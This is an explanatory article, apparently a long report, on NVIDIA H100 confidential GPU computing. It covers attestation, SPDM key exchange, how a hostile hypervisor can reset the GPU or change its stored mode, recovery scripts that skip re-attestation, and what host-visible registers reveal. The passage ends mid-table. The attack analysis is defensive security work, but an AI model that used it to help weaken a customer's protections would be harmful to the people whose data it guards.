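# Trust in GPU Confidential Computing: Hypervisor Resets and Gaps in Attestation

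## How a confidential GPU is meant to keep data from its host

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that let a customer run programs on a rented server while the server's operator can neither read nor alter them. Encryption can protect data while it crosses a network or sits on a disk, but a program has to work on unencrypted data. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the machine can copy that data from memory while the program runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by isolating the running program from the rest of the machine. The hardware also signs evidence, known as attestation, that lets the customer check what is running before sending it anything secret.

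Makers of central processors (CPUs) were the first to build confidential computing into their chips. NVIDIA followed with the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, and opened its confidential mode to early users in July 2023. Most large AI models run on GPUs, so a user's prompt, the model's answer and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) all sit in GPU memory during a request. A clinic might want to send questions about patients to a model in a cloud data centre without letting the cloud company read them. A developer might want to run a model on rented machines without letting the machines' owner copy the weights. Confidential GPUs are meant to make both possible, but how well they protect the data depends on which powers the operator keeps over the machine and on what the signed evidence leaves out.

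### Why customers distrust the hypervisor

Cloud companies usually divide a physical server among several customers using a hypervisor. This host software creates virtual machines (VMs), each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and assigns them processor time, memory and devices such as GPUs. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read all the memory of its VMs and GPUs. A customer therefore has to trust the cloud company's staff and trust that nobody else has taken over the hypervisor.

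An intrusion at the South Korean provider NHN Cloud shows why people distrust the host. NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea and the retailer Coupang, and runs the country's national AI data centre in Gwangju. On 6 December 2026 it published a notice that attackers had broken into the Gwangju site. *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (Antipov, 2026) reports that they made their first attempt on 29 November. They exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers, the software through which an operating system controls the GPU. This got them into the site's container environment, where packaged programs run side by side on one operating system. From there they reached the hypervisor and installed malware. Some customers' virtual servers on the compromised hypervisor then exchanged traffic with outside systems.

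On 7 December, 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* reported the company's statement that it had confirmed no leak of personal data. Two days later, 차 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’*, reported that the breach had spread from Gwangju to a second data centre in Pangyo and that NHN Cloud had linked it to a leak at the payment service NHN Payco. Payco said the leak exposed the details of about 5.7 million individual members and 360,000 merchants, including names, phone numbers, bank account numbers and, for some members, national registration numbers. NHN Cloud took six days from the first intrusion attempt to confirm the breach.

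Much about the attack method is still unknown. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* notes that there is no driver version, no catalogue number for the flaw, and no explanation of how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors. It suggests one plausible route, which it labels as its own interpretation. A GPU driver runs with high privilege on the host, and containers share the host's kernel (the core of its operating system), so a flaw in the driver can let an attacker escape a container. NVIDIA had disclosed five serious driver flaws on 30 September, but as Antipov notes, nobody has linked them to this attack.

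None of these four accounts mentions confidential VMs or GPUs in confidential mode, and it is not known whether any ran on the infected hosts. The accounts also don't trace the Payco records to a hypervisor that read a customer's memory. The case therefore supports the premise of confidential computing, that attackers can control a hypervisor for days before its owner notices, but it did not test the protection.

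### A virtual machine that its own host cannot read

A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates. The hypervisor can start the VM, stop it and give it processor time, but cannot read or alter that memory. AMD calls this feature SEV-SNP, and Intel calls it TDX. The CPU does not share the encryption keys with software. It also tracks which pages of memory belong to which VM, and when any other software tries to read a private page, the hardware blocks the access and raises a fault.

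A VM can't use only private pages, because it has to exchange data with network cards, disks and GPUs. It can therefore mark some pages as shared. The hypervisor and the devices can read and write shared pages freely, so the VM has to encrypt anything secret before putting it there.

A GPU with its own protections still needs a confidential VM beside it, because a GPU does not run a service by itself. The prompt arrives over the network at the CPU, where a program unpacks it, sends it to the GPU and collects the answer. The NVIDIA driver also runs on the CPU, inside the VM, and holds the keys for all traffic with the GPU. If the hypervisor could read the VM's memory, it could take the prompt before encryption, or take the keys and decrypt everything afterwards. It could also tamper with the program that checks the GPU's evidence. NVIDIA's own description of the design, *Confidential Compute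 on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), therefore requires a CPU with such protection, and names Arm's equivalent, CCA, as well as the AMD and Intel versions.

Everything inside the confidential VM, including its GPU driver, belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A flaw in the host's driver, such as the one NHN Cloud reported, should gain an attacker nothing against a confidential VM, because the host is already untrusted. But an attacker who could trigger the same flaw in the VM's own copy of the driver would be working inside the VM, where the data is unencrypted.

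### What the H100 adds

NVIDIA built on a feature of its earlier GPUs, which could set aside a region of memory for copy-protected films. Any engine on the chip that read from this region, except the secured display hardware, would fault if it then tried to write anywhere else. On its Ampere generation, the one before the H100's, NVIDIA adapted the idea into a partial protection for computing. It kept data secret, but it did not keep code secret or stop an attacker from altering either one. The H100, the first product of the Hopper generation, was the first to aim to keep both data and code secret and to protect both from alteration.

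In confidential mode, the H100 divides its memory into an unprotected region and a protected one, which is meant to hold prompts, weights and intermediate results. A filter that NVIDIA calls the PCIe firewall covers the PCIe connection, the standard link between a server's CPU and its add-on cards. It blocks the CPU from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers. A similar filter covers NVLink, the faster connection between neighbouring GPUs. User programs can move data out of the protected region only through the GPU's copying hardware, or DMA engine, which encrypts whatever it moves.

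Most servers also contain a small separate controller that lets technicians inspect and update components remotely, and chips have debugging ports. According to Nertney, the H100 in confidential mode disables its debugging port and limits the controller to general information about the card's health. It also switches off the performance counters, because someone watching them could infer what a program was doing. Developers need those counters to tune their code, so NVIDIA added a development setting that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on.

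The hypervisor, or an administrator working through the maintenance controller, chooses between these settings. A change takes effect only after a function-level reset, a standard command that returns the GPU to its initial state and wipes its memory. The customer therefore depends on the operator to switch the protection on. A hostile operator can leave it off or choose the development setting. The customer's defence is to check the GPU's signed evidence before sending it anything secret.

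### Keys and evidence before the first prompt

When the confidential VM starts, its driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity and agree on keys with its user. The driver and GPU must agree on a secret even though the hypervisor can read and change every message they exchange.

The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the textbook form, both sides know a public number $g$ and do their arithmetic modulo a large prime. The driver picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$; the GPU picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b$. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, so both hold $g^{ab}$. An eavesdropper who sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ has no practical way to compute $g^{ab}$ from them. The encryption keys for all later traffic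 come from this shared value.

The key exchange alone would not stop the hypervisor from answering in the GPU's place, agreeing on one key with the driver and another with the GPU, and reading everything sent between them. The GPU therefore has to prove its identity. Each H100 has a private key burned into fuses on the chip, and NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key. Nertney states that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. By checking the certificate and the signatures that depend on it, the driver can confirm that it is communicating with a real H100.

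A real H100 might still run outdated firmware or have confidential mode switched off. Measurements deal with this. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a component or a setting: a short, fixed-length value computed from the component's full contents. To cover a whole start-up sequence in one value, the hardware chains the hashes. It keeps a register $m$, and for each new component $x_i$ it computes

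$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, x_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean that the old value and the new component go in together. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice.

In a toy version that we can check by hand, each component is a number and the register starts at 0. To record a component, we multiply the register by 31, add the component's number, and keep the remainder after division by 997. The table shows a normal start and one in which somebody has changed the kernel from 45 to 46.

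| Component | Normal input | Register | Altered input | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 45 | 417 | 46 | 418 |
| Kernel command line | 30 | 993 | 30 | 27 |

Anyone who expects 993 and receives 27 knows that something differs, even though the last component was the same both times. Under the toy rule, however, an attacker who has changed the kernel could set the command line to 996 and bring the register back to 993. A real hash function must prevent this, and nobody knows how to find such a compensating input for a function like SHA-256. But even a perfect hash function covers only what goes into it. If the start-up code never fed the command line into the chain, the register would stop at 417 whatever the command line was, and the evidence would not show that an attacker had changed the command line.

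Attestation is the signed delivery of such measurements. The H100 has hardware slots for up to 64 of them. Hashing all its registers and memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA selected the registers that matter most for security. The GPU signs the measurements and sends them in a report, which also shows whether the development setting is active. A verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference manifest (RIM), which lists the expected values for each firmware and driver version. The CPU signs separate evidence about the confidential VM. A remote user needs both, because the VM could log every prompt even if the GPU is sound. The GPU accepts computing work only after its report has passed and software in the VM has then set it to "ready".

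### One prompt, there and back

Suppose someone types "Is 10 mg of warfarin a day too much for my mother?" into a phone. The phone encrypts the question with TLS, the protocol that secure websites use. The owner of the Wi-Fi network, the internet provider and the data centre's routers therefore handle only ciphertext.

TLS protects the question only until it reaches the machine that holds the key for the other end of the connection. On many websites that machine is a load balancer, a server at the edge of the data centre that distributes requests, and its operator can read everything that passes through it. The question stays private only if the encryption, either the TLS connection itself or a further layer within it, ends inside the confidential VM. The phone's software also needs a way to tell from the attestation that the key belongs to that VM. The GPU provides none of this, so a service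 can get it wrong even if the hardware has no flaws.

The encrypted packets reach the VM through shared memory, which the hypervisor can access. A server program inside the VM decrypts them and writes the question to private memory in plain text. The CPU's isolation prevents the hypervisor from reading it there. Other software in the VM can read it if it has the privileges, so memory encryption does not protect against a careless logging tool or a deliberate back door. The defence against these is to measure the VM's software, which works only if someone has examined that software and knows which values to expect.

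The server program now splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that language models operate on, and must get them to the GPU. Because the GPU cannot read the VM's private pages, the driver encrypts the tokens and places them in the staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer), an area of shared memory from which the GPU fetches them over the PCIe link. Along the way, the hypervisor can copy or overwrite the encrypted data, and someone with physical access to the server could fit an interposer, a device that plugs in between the card and its socket and records all the traffic.

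What they would get is the output of AES-GCM, a standard cipher, with a 256-bit key. For each message the cipher takes the key and a 96-bit initialisation vector (IV), produces from them a stream of bits that look random, and combines this stream with the message by the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕. The IV must never repeat under one key. If two messages $P_1$ and $P_2$ went out under the same stream $S$, an eavesdropper could combine the two ciphertexts and the stream would cancel out:

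$$(P_1 \oplus S) \oplus (P_2 \oplus S) = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

That result does not contain the key, and correctly guessing one message would reveal the other. The H100 and the driver avoid this by changing the IV with every message, and NVIDIA's software replaces the key when it runs out of unused IVs.

AES-GCM also gives each message a tag that only a holder of the key can compute. If the hypervisor flips a single bit in the staging buffer, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails with an error. The changing IV also protects against replay, in which the hypervisor saves a valid message and sends it again later. Nertney explains that this works because the receiver ignores any IV that comes with a message and uses its own running count. If the hypervisor records message 41 and sends it when the GPU expects message 58, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the 58th IV, and the tag check fails.

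The GPU's copying hardware decrypts the tokens and writes them into the protected region, which already holds the model's weights, loaded by the same route when the service started. The question is now unencrypted again, because the H100 does not encrypt its own working memory. This lets it compute at practically the same speed as without confidential mode. It relies on the firewalls to keep out the CPU and neighbouring GPUs. To prevent physical tapping, it relies on the memory being in the same package as the processor, with no socket where an interposer would fit.

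The answer takes the same path in reverse. The model produces it one token at a time. The copying hardware encrypts the output and places it in the staging buffer, the driver checks and decrypts it, and the server program turns the tokens back into text and sends it to the phone over TLS. Encrypting and staging the data slows transfers. At the 2023 release, the CPU could encrypt only about 4 gigabytes per second for the GPU, which hurts programs that move a lot of data and compute little. A language model with its weights already loaded tends to move little data and compute a lot, so it is less affected. The hypervisor can still see how much data moves and when, but it cannot read the contents.

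### What the design is supposed to withstand

A threat model states which attackers a system should resist and what they may do. Nertney lists software attacks as in scope for the H100, including those by a malicious hypervisor. Also in scope are attacks on the cryptography, replays of old data, and rollbacks, in which an attacker installs an older version of genuine software because it contains a known hole. The scope extends to simple physical attacks, such as interposers on PCIe and on the server's main memory. Of these two, the GPU can protect only against the PCIe interposer. Main memory belongs to the CPU, and its protection is only as good as AMD's or Intel's encryption.

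Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope, including opening the chip package to probe the circuits or read out the fuses. This exclusion matters more for an operator, who has unlimited time alone with the hardware, than for a remote attacker. However, such attacks require a laboratory and can destroy the device.

The design also requires customers to trust the manufacturers. NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware on the GPU, certifies the identity keys and publishes the reference values. A customer who distrusts NVIDIA has no independent authority for any of these. Customers must trust AMD or Intel in the same way for the CPU. The description of the H100's defences also comes from NVIDIA, and it dates from the early-access release, when the company still advised customers against using real secrets.

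The threat model also excludes denial of service. The hypervisor decides when the VM runs, carries its network traffic and controls power to the GPU, so it can always stop the service. The design has to ensure that stopping the service reveals no data. According to Nertney, the keys are held in hardware slots that the hypervisor can't access, and they are lost when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. A host that stops the service in the middle of the warfarin question should be left with an unanswered request and ciphertext whose key no longer exists.

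## Function-level resets: what the hypervisor can do to a running GPU

The hypervisor can interrupt the warfarin question by resetting the GPU, without stopping the VM or cutting the power. Confidential mode does not remove this ability. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented the H100's design on behalf of NVIDIA and Microsoft in *Hopper Confidential Computing* (2023). Their diagram puts the hypervisor outside the trusted computing base but gives it "Limited Access (e.g.: GPU Reset)".

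A reset stops whatever the GPU is doing, so the customer loses service. The customer may also lose data, depending on what remains in the GPU afterwards and how the VM's software reacts.

### How the host requests a reset

Every PCIe device has a configuration space, a small block of registers with a standard layout. The host's operating system uses it to identify the device, assign it addresses and switch basic features on and off. One card can contain several functions, which software treats as separate devices. Many graphics cards, for example, have a second function for sound. Host software can start a function-level reset (FLR) by setting one bit in a function's configuration space. The function then drops its unfinished work and returns to its initial state, while the rest of the server keeps running.

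Hosts routinely reset GPUs to return them to a known state before assigning them to another VM. The GPU cloud company CloudRift published its logs after resets went wrong. *Bug Bounty* (Trifonov, 2025) describes RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 cards, not in confidential mode, that sometimes stopped responding. In the log, the host checked a card one second after the reset, then after two seconds, four, eight and so on, and gave up after 65. In another entry, the host had timed out waiting for the card to finish a pending transaction and was "performing function level reset anyway".

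A confidential VM can't block the request either. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the VM can access the GPU's configuration space only through the hypervisor, which performs the reads and writes. *GPU Confidential Computing*, part of the documentation for the confidential AI network Cocoon, describes an assigned GPU as giving the VM direct access with "no hypervisor mediation", which fits the data the VM and the GPU exchange but not the reset, which the host still controls.

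A bus reset affects more of the machine than a function-level reset. The host sends it through a bridge, which connects a group of PCIe devices to the rest of the server, and every device below the bridge resets together. If several customers' GPUs share a bridge, all of those customers lose service.

The server's management controller has its own network connection and can switch the server's power off and on, which resets everything inside. In the start-up sequence that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud give, the controller only stores the GPU's new confidential mode, and the host then triggers the reset that puts it into effect. In principle, an attacker who had taken over the controller but not the hypervisor could therefore store a weaker mode and wait for the host's next routine reset.

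### Why the request needs no key

The reset command appears to be unencrypted. This is an inference from the order of events at start-up. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud don't call the reset unencrypted, and mention it only as an example of the access that the host keeps. The host triggers the reset, the GPU's firmware wipes the memory and sets up the firewalls, and the driver in the VM opens an SPDM session only after that. The GPU therefore has to obey a reset request before the session exists, when there is no agreed key that could encrypt the request or prove who sent it. Later, the driver and the GPU do share keys, but the hypervisor can still reset the GPU without having any of them.

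"Unencrypted" therefore means that the request is sent outside the SPDM session, so it is neither encrypted nor authenticated. The lack of encryption is harmless because the request contains no secret, but without authentication the GPU cannot distinguish a technician's reset from an attacker's. Someone with physical access could probably send a reset request too. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of protected GPU designs, describes injecting malicious PCIe packets with specialised hardware as feasible.

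NVIDIA could have made the GPU require proof of the customer's consent before a reset, but the keys for that proof exist only while the customer's driver is running. If the VM crashed, nobody could authorise a reset, and the operator could not give the GPU to another customer. The operator also needs resets to change the GPU's mode and to recover it when it stops responding. Blocking resets would not stop a hostile operator from cutting power to the GPU.

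NVIDIA accepts the resulting loss of service. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an update of the 2023 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) still exclude denial of service from the threat model and promise only that the encryption keys stay secret.

### What a reset erases and what it leaves

A hostile host might set the GPU's stored confidential mode to "off", reset the GPU while prompts are in its memory, and read the memory once the GPU has restarted without protection. Memory chips do not always lose their contents as soon as a machine restarts. In a cold boot attack, the attacker cools the chips so that the contents last longer, restarts the machine and reads what is left. According to the survey, cold boot attacks could work against protected GPUs, and many designs do not clear memory between programs.

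The H100 defends against this by wiping its memory before anyone can read it. Nertney's 2023 white paper describes a lock that blocks access to the GPU's memory during the reset until the firmware has wiped it. The firmware also clears the registers and the small, fast memories on the chip. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud add that the wipe happens whatever the old and new modes are. Until it finishes, the CPU can't use any of the address ranges it normally uses to reach the GPU's registers and memory. The host's plan would therefore leave it with an empty GPU in ordinary mode. If the host interrupted the wipe with a second reset, the same rules imply that the wipe would start again with the memory still locked, although neither source discusses that case.

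The table shows what should happen to each part of the GPU's state, and whether NVIDIA documents that behavior or it is inferred from other facts about the design.

| State | After a function-level reset | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Session keys in the GPU | Gone | Documented |
| Prompts, weights and partial answers in GPU memory | Wiped before the memory opens | Documented |
| Firmware | Loaded again after a signature check | Documented |
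| Stored confidential mode | Unchanged, and now in force | Documented |
| Identity key in the chip's fuses | Unchanged | Inferred |
| Key that signs attestation reports | Identical if the firmware is identical | Inferred |
| Encrypted messages in the staging buffer | Unaffected, since they are in the server's memory | Inferred |

The GPU keeps its mode setting in an EEPROM, a small memory chip on the card that holds its contents without power, so the setting survives resets. Host software can write a new value at any time, but a running GPU stays in the mode it started in. If the host stores "off" while a GPU is running in confidential mode, nothing changes for the customer until the next reset, when the GPU reads the stored value and starts without protection. According to the *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023), only a privileged call from the host can change the setting,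 so a customer inside the VM can't correct it.

A reset also gives the host a chance to change the firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the hardware blocks changes from the time the firmware loads until the next reset. At start-up, the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but the host could still roll back to an older signed version. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, assume an attacker who can rewrite the firmware stored on the card. They also found that part of the firmware comes from the VM, whose driver sends it to the GPU at start-up. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it. The host can therefore replace the firmware stored on the card, but not the part that the customer's driver supplies.

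Gu and colleagues report that the GPU derives its signing key by combining the secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware. If neither has changed, the GPU should derive the same key after a reset, so a verifier could not detect the reset by comparing the keys from before and after.

No publicly known attack has leaked data by resetting a confidential GPU. Gu and colleagues found several weaknesses in the traffic between the driver and the GPU, but they list no leaks through a reset. This is only weak reassurance, because they took their description of the wipe from NVIDIA's patents without testing it, and the firmware that performs the wipe is closed. Users therefore have to trust NVIDIA's claim that the memory is empty when it becomes accessible.

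### Passing the GPU to the next customer

Cloud companies use resets mostly to move a GPU from one customer to another. When the first customer's VM ends and its driver exits, the GPU locks, and no other VM can open an SPDM session with it until it is reset. This prevents an operator from skipping the wipe that comes with a reset, whether to save time or to leave the first customer's data for an accomplice in the second VM. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the rule exists to protect user data.

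The rule sets no deadline for the wipe. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud place it at the GPU's next start, not at the end of the first customer's session. Nertney and Mandakolathur's later account includes a clean-up before the VM shuts down, but a hostile host can kill a VM without an orderly shutdown. Prompts and weights might then stay unencrypted in GPU memory until the host chose to reset the card. The firewalls should still keep the host's software out, but an attacker willing to open the chip package would have more time to prepare. NVIDIA's threat model excludes that attack.

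The second customer has to consider the opposite danger, that the first customer left something behind in the GPU. The wipe and the fresh signature check on the firmware should remove anything that was stored only in memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that customers can't gain permanent administrative control of a GPU from inside their VMs. But the stored mode carries over, so the second customer gets whichever mode the operator last chose and has to check it before sending any data.

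### A reset in the middle of an answer

Suppose the model has produced 40 tokens of its answer about warfarin when the host resets the GPU. The question is unencrypted in the VM's private memory and in the GPU's protected region. The first 40 tokens have already reached the phone. The staging buffer holds encrypted messages from the last few moments.

The reset destroys the GPU's copy of the question, the model's weights and the GPU's session keys. The VM keeps running, and its memory, protected by the CPU, still holds the question and the driver's copy of the old session keys. By contrast, Red Hat's *Confidential guest reset QEMU hypervisor design choices and approach* explains that trying to reset an SEV-SNP or TDX VM itself used to terminate it, because the VM's initial state can't change after launch.

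The driver then sends its next command, encrypted with a key that the GPU no longer has. The command fails, the server program has no more tokens to send, and the person with the phone gets only part of an answer. The host holds ciphertext that it could have copied without a reset. It can't decrypt this ciphertext, because the GPU's keys are gone and the driver's keys are in memory that the host can't read.

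Reloading 60 gigabytes of weights after a reset takes 15 seconds if the CPU can encrypt 4 gigabytes per second for the GPU, the rate at the H100's early release. A host that reset the GPU every ten seconds would therefore prevent the service from ever answering, though the customer would not lose any data.

Resets can have similar effects by accident. When CloudRift's cards failed to come back after a reset, the company had to reboot the whole server before it could assign them to another VM. It later paid a bounty for a workaround. Trifonov reports no such trouble with the company's H100s. Because resets can fail by accident, an operator can blame a sudden loss of the GPU on faulty hardware, and the customer may be unable to disprove it.

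### When the VM reconnects without checking

A reset threatens confidentiality if the VM's software starts using the GPU again without finding out what has changed. The interrupted session can't simply resume. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that the driver can load only once each time the GPU starts, and according to Nertney's deployment guide, the GPU won't negotiate a second SPDM session without an FLR. If the driver exits by mistake, the VM loses the GPU until someone resets it, so NVIDIA tells customers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

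After a hostile reset, however, the GPU can still accept a new session. A securely configured VM would stop taking prompts and shut down, or treat the GPU as an unknown device and attest it again. But a recovery script might simply reload the driver, mark the GPU as ready and copy the weights back. The new session would have strong new keys, but the VM would be sharing them with a device that nobody had attested since the reset.

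Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A customer might check the evidence at 10:00 and send a prompt at 10:05. If the host stores a weaker mode and resets the GPU at 10:02, the evidence no longer describes the GPU's current state. The customer's phone has no direct connection to the GPU, so it can't detect the reset.

The next table compares the two ways to recover. Its entries are inferred from the documented design, since nobody appears to have published tests of these cases.

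| What the host changes | VM reconnects without attestation | VM repeats full attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Service resumes | Passes |
| Mode to "off" | No encrypted session; the result depends on the VM's software | Report shows the mode |
| Mode to the development setting | Probably goes unnoticed | Report shows the mode |
| Firmware to an older signed version | Probably goes unnoticed | Report shows the version, but may still pass |
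| GPU to another genuine one in confidential mode | Probably goes unnoticed | Passes unless the verifier expects a particular GPU |

Old firmware can pass because, according to Gu and colleagues, the verifier reads the firmware version from the GPU's report and fetches the reference manifest for that version. An old version will match its own manifest. To reject an old version, the customer has to set a minimum version or rely on NVIDIA having revoked the old one.

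A swap for another genuine GPU is less serious. Each GPU has its own identity certificate, so a customer who recorded the first GPU's certificate would notice the change. Most customers have little reason to record it, because a second H100 in confidential mode should also keep the data from the host. The swap would matter if the operator had physically tampered with the replacement card. An imitation GPU would fail if someone checked its certificate.

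The development setting is harder to judge because NVIDIA has described it in conflicting ways. The 2023 and 2025 white papers describe it as confidential mode with encryption on and only the performance counters unblocked. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides state that the protections are off, although the driver uses the same paths as in confidential mode. NVIDIA's developer website also describes a partial mode "with security protections disabled". If the white papers are right, a host that switched to this setting could watch the counters and infer something about the program. If the other two descriptions are right, the host might be able to read prompts. It is prudent to treat a GPU in this setting as unprotected.

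According to all of these descriptions, programs run much as they would in confidential mode. A recovery script that only tested whether the model was producing answers again would probably miss the change. Checking NVIDIA's signature on the report would not reveal it either, because a genuine GPU with genuine firmware can be in the development setting, so the customer has to check the mode itself.

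An attestation program can also accept a GPU after requiring it to pass very few checks. The first sample program in the deployment guide requires only that the VM contain an NVIDIA GPU and that the GPU have returned a report. The guide explains this, then gives a fuller policy with 28 checks, including whether the certificates are valid and whether the measurements match the reference values. None of the 28 has a name that mentions whether the GPU is in production or development mode. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list that mode among the states the GPU measures, so the wrong mode should presumably fail the comparison of measurements. The short sample runs that comparison, but its policy does not require a match. A recovery script that copied the sample and relied on the policy's result could therefore accept a GPU with wrong measurements.

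### Attesting again after a reset

The host can't change the GPU's mode without a reset, and a reset destroys the session keys, so the host can't switch the GPU to a weaker mode during a session. If the VM opens a session and then obtains and checks the GPU's report, every later message that decrypts correctly with the same keys is evidence that nobody has reset the GPU since. This doesn't rule out other changes. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud note that some measurements are dynamic, meaning they can change after start-up while software is running on the GPU.

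A new session is therefore the right time to attest again. The VM can request a report at any time, and in Nertney's white paper the verifier includes a fresh random number of at least 128 bits in each request. The GPU signs this number along with its measurements, so the host cannot reuse a report it saved before the reset.

Attesting the GPU on a fixed schedule is weaker than attesting it after starting each new session. A VM that attested its GPU every ten minutes and reconnected automatically after errors could send almost ten minutes of prompts to a GPU in the wrong mode. It would send none if it attested the GPU after starting each session, before copying over the weights or any prompt. The deployment guide treats the frequency of checks as a matter of policy and gives an example in which the cloud company needs no such policy. In that case, the customer or whoever writes the VM's software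 decides how often to check.

A person using a chatbot usually hasn't written any of that software. To rely on it, the user needs evidence that the VM is running a particular program, and someone needs to have read the part of that program that handles GPU failures.

Evidence from the VM's start-up can also go out of date. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe an Azure arrangement in which a program inside the VM adds the GPU's measurements to a virtual TPM, an emulated security chip that chains hashes in its registers. A remote customer can then check the VM and the GPU together. But a GPU reset does not reset the virtual TPM. Unless the program attests the GPU again and records the new result, the customer will receive correctly signed measurements from before the reset.

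## What the host can still see and change on an H100

A VM can confirm that it has a genuine H100 in the right mode by attesting the GPU after every reset, but the attestation doesn't show how much of the traffic between the VM and the GPU the host can still read. Most descriptions of the H100 say that this traffic is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which measures how fast language models run on protected hardware, states that all command buffers, GPU programs and data transfers over PCIe are encrypted and authenticated.

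Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found that the driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of their messages but leave much of the information around those contents in plaintext, in memory that the host can read. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, published the study in July 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. A revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, was presented at the machine-learning conference MLSys in 2026 and also describes the GPU's firmware and signing keys.

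The team tested an H100 with firmware version 96.00.61 and two driver versions. With the older one, 550.54.15, NVIDIA (2024) moved confidential mode from early access to general release. NVIDIA publishes the source code of only one part of the system, the GPU driver's kernel modules. The team added logging code to these modules and replaced OpenSSL, a common encryption library, with a version that recorded each encryption and decryption. They also dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor to see it as a hostile host would.

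They could not inspect the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. For those parts they relied on patents, talks and forum posts, and labeled their guesses. Their experiments covered one confidential GPU at a time. Much of their detail comes from logs inside the VM, and a hostile host would not have those logs.

### The GPU's security processors

NVIDIA divides the security work among several engines on the chip, which are separate from the cores that run the model. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the signature on the firmware that the driver supplies for the next engine.

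That next engine, the GPU System Processor (GSP), manages the GPU's memory and other resources. It is also the GPU's endpoint in the SPDM session. Only the kernel driver communicates with it, so a user's program can't send it commands directly.

NVIDIA designed another engine, the Secure Processor (SEC2), specifically for confidential mode. It checks signed commands, decrypts data and wipes memory that programs no longer need. It cannot encrypt, so it cannot send a secret back to the driver. Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA built it this way.

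The copy engines move most of the data in and out of the protected region, and they can both encrypt and decrypt.

NVIDIA's accounts conflict on part of this division. According to its patents, SEC2 creates attestation reports and switches the GPU into confidential mode, but according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's presentation, the FSP does both. The difference has little effect on security because the customer has to trust both engines anyway.

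### Forty-four keys from one secret

The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the secret they agree on in the SPDM session. The table groups them by purpose.

| Engine | Number of keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 2 | Management commands and replies |
| GSP | 2 | Small memory transfers in each direction |
| GSP | 2 | Reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 4 | Work that CUDA and the kernel drivers send to SEC2 |
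| SEC2 | 2 | Commands to wipe memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data |

The H100 has eight logical copy engines. Each engine has one pair of keys for ordinary programs and another for the kernel drivers. Each pair has one key for data going to the GPU and one for data coming back, so there are $8 \times 2 \times 2 = 32$ keys.

Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. They also prevent a reflection attack, in which the host sends the driver's own message back as if it came from the GPU. The driver would fail to decrypt the message because it uses a different key for messages from the GPU.

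Programs can open several channels, or queues of work, on the same copy engine. These channels share keys, but each keeps its own running count of initialisation vectors. Two channels with the same key must therefore never use the same vector.

The SEC2 keys protect only data sent to SEC2, so SEC2's signals to the driver are unprotected.

### What the control registers reveal

Before confidential mode existed, an administrator could read and change a GPU's settings through its control registers. The host reaches them through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. Even in confidential mode, the PCIe firewall leaves some registers open so that the operator can manage the card.

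Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. They ran it once with confidential mode off and once with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In their MLSys slides, Gu and colleagues summarise this as the firewall hiding 99.78% of the control registers. That overstates what the scan can show, because about 92% of the fields returned zero or an error even with confidential mode off, and many of those addresses may have no register behind them. It is fairer to count the fields that returned a nonzero value, which fell from about 333,000 to 1,042 with confidential mode on. By that count the firewall hid 99.7% of what the host could read before, so the conclusion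 is nearly the same.

Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of the 1,042 remaining fields mean. They may hold harmless data, such as a temperature or a model number, but NVIDIA has not published the specifications needed to check. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what each field does and why the host needs it.

The scan also tested only reads. A register that returns zero might still accept writes from the host, so the host may be able to change settings it can't see.

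### Six routes between the VM and the GPU

Gu and colleagues identified six routes that data takes between the VM's private memory and the GPU's protected region. The next table separates what they observed from what they think an attacker might do. They did not carry out any of the manipulations in the last column.

| Route | What the host can observe | What the host might be able to change |
|---|---|---|
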